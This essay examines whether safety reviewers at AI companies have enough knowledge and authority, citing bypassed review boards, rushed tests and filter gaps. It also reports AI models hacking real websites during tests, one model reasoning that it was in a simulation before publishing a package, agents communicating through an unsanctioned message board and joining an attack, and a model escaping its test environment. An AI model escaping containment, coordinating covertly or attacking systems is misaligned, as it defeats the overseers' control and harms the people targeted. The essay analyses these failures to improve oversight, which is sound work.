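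OpenAI consulted its testers, but in 2022 Microsoft tried GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI use this joint board to review powerful models before their first release. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4, among other models.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a *New Yorker* investigation into the episode. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention it at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that people had "kind of completely ignored" the breach.

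The directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The safety board may have been holding the other two back or may not have reached them yet, but the directors had no reason to ask which while they believed it had approved all three.

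In February 2023, soon after the public launch of Microsoft's new Bing, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered similar behavior months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about the missing approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

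We don't know whether the safety board would have objected, or whether an objection would have worked. According to techyes, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI staff warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing because reducing its strange and inaccurate answers might take time. Microsoft launched anyway and had to limit the chatbot's replies within days. OpenAI's staff understood the danger fairly well, but the decision was Microsoft's because it owned Bing. The easiest way for a company to prevent this kind of bypass is a technical lock that stops engineers from connecting a new model to real users until the review body releases it.

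### Reviews that started too late

A company can also weaken its reviewers by giving them less time. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees had complained about the company squeezing GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Some said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In the Sun Journal's version of the story, a company representative says he saw in April that time would be short and agreed on a fallback plan with senior leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He says the team also rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start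 as soon as the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The fallback plan was a good idea. A reviewer will need overwhelming evidence to stop a launch if that leaves the company with nothing to announce, but a serious doubt might be enough for her to swap one version for another. Rehearsals help only with planned tests, though. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when it had once given them months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on known tests, but it is less likely to shorten the time people need to think of new ones.

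### Eleven months without filters

In other cases, reviewers raised no objection. Anthropic first launched models with its biological-weapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

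The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so a reviewer who checked the logs would have found no record of suspicious requests. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, many of them poorly, and Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms during that time. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red teaming. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger. It also now thinks other gaps like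 this one are more likely than it had believed, which seems right.

The February 2026 risk report did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk that its models posed that month from very low to low.

Some engineer presumably knew about the setting but didn't realise what it did to the contractors' traffic. A reviewer without that engineer's skill could have caught the problem by asking for a list of every way a person can reach the model, then having someone send the same forbidden test request through each. The hard part would have been getting access, because she would have needed an account on a platform that the company had overlooked in its own risk report.

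The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the gap, but an outsider's tip exposed a related one in the same month. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned about the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes.

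### Tests that reached the real internet

Texas congressman Greg Casar's public letter to Anthropic (2026) gives dates for the three incidents in which the company's models hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. The earliest happened in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

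The number of runs with unintended access is less certain. Mowshowitz took it to be 141,006, but Casar uses that figure for all the runs that Anthropic reviewed. If Casar is right, the number could be much lower.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a software package. It recognized that this "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Anyone who had read that passage in April would have had reason to check whether the test environment was sealed off from the internet. An engineer can do this by simply trying to open an ordinary web page from inside it.

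Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at Irregular, a security company, had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He complained that Anthropic's reply left this out. He is probably right that a company should be able to name the person who reads those logs, though he is a critic of Anthropic and his letter argues a case. Anthropic has said the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour, and has agreed to an independent review by METR.

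OpenAI's own technical report, cited by Casar, acknowledges that an internal team noticed the company's models communicating without permission in late May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Nobody passed the observation upwards as important, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

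A veto wouldn't have helped this team, because it apparently didn't realise that it had anything to object to. It had enough facts, but it needed someone to connect an odd observation with what the models might do next. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that the company underestimated this. A rule might have made up for some of the missing insight. If any unauthorised communication between agents had to be reported to the safety team within a day, whether or not it seemed serious, someone else would have had about six weeks to think about it.

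### Launches that did not happen on time

It is much harder to find a case in which a company held back a model after a named reviewer objected. The closest cases are delays for safety reasons in which the reviewers' role is unclear.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its downloadable model. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the model back once people had it. OpenAI released the model on August 5. The outside experts who reviewed OpenAI's tests of the model got the company to change its testing method, but nobody has published evidence that their comments caused the delay.

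According to Casar, after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI quarantined the model involved and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic also paused releases of new advanced models in November for safety reasons. These expensive decisions show that large AI companies will sometimes wait. But OpenAI waited only after a public failure, and a reviewer is supposed to bring about the delay before one happens.

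The Next Web mentions two more models that Anthropic kept from the public: one that had escaped from its test environment and emailed a researcher, and Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, including that it could be too specialised to sell or that releasing it might speed up competitors. Neither account mentions an objection from a reviewer.

### Why the successes are missing

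A successful objection leaves little for outsiders to find. The builders fix the problem or quietly drop the feature, no customer is hurt, and journalists and senators have nothing to investigate. The company also has reasons to keep quiet, because disclosing what it stopped would reveal its plans to competitors and might help someone sue over a similar product it did launch. Even the reviewer usually can't prove she was right, since the harm she predicted never happened.

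An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose a company's reviewers object to 40 of the 200 launches they review. The company fixes or delays 30 of these and launches the other 10 unchanged. Two of those 10 go badly wrong, and both failures become public. The reviewers also miss serious flaws in 12 launches, and outsiders eventually hear about the flaws in 3 of them. The company talks publicly about only one of the 30 objections it accepted.

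| | What happened | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Objection accepted | 30 | 1 |
| Objection overruled, launch went badly | 2 | 2 |
| Objection overruled, no harm followed | 8 | 0 |
| Reviewers missed a serious flaw | 12 | 3 |

The company accepted 75% of the objections, but to the public it appears to have accepted only one in three. Every overruled reviewer the public hears about was right, yet for 8 of the 10 overruled objections, the harm they warned of did not occur. Some of those 8 were false alarms, and in others the company was lucky.

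The public cases also distort the comparison between knowledge and authority. In the example, reviewers missed six serious flaws for every one on which managers overruled them, but in the public cases the ratio is only three to two. An overruled objection leaves behind an email, and often an angry employee, whereas a flaw that nobody noticed may never be found. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months and might have lasted longer. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how much reviewers lack authority compared with knowledge.

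Secrecy can also hide cases in which reviewers were overruled. Those employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, and Microsoft's test in India took years to become widely known. Since banks and AI laboratories don't publish their reviewers' objections, outsiders can't estimate how large either effect is.

A company's directors could find out whether objections change decisions by keeping a simple register. For each objection, it would record what the reviewer predicted, who made the decision and why, and what had happened a year later. It would have to include overruled objections that came to nothing, or the directors, like everyone else, would see a sample skewed toward objections that proved right. It should also list the failures that no reviewer predicted and note whether anyone in the company had known the decisive fact. At OpenAI, that note would have pointed to the team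 that saw the agents talking in May.
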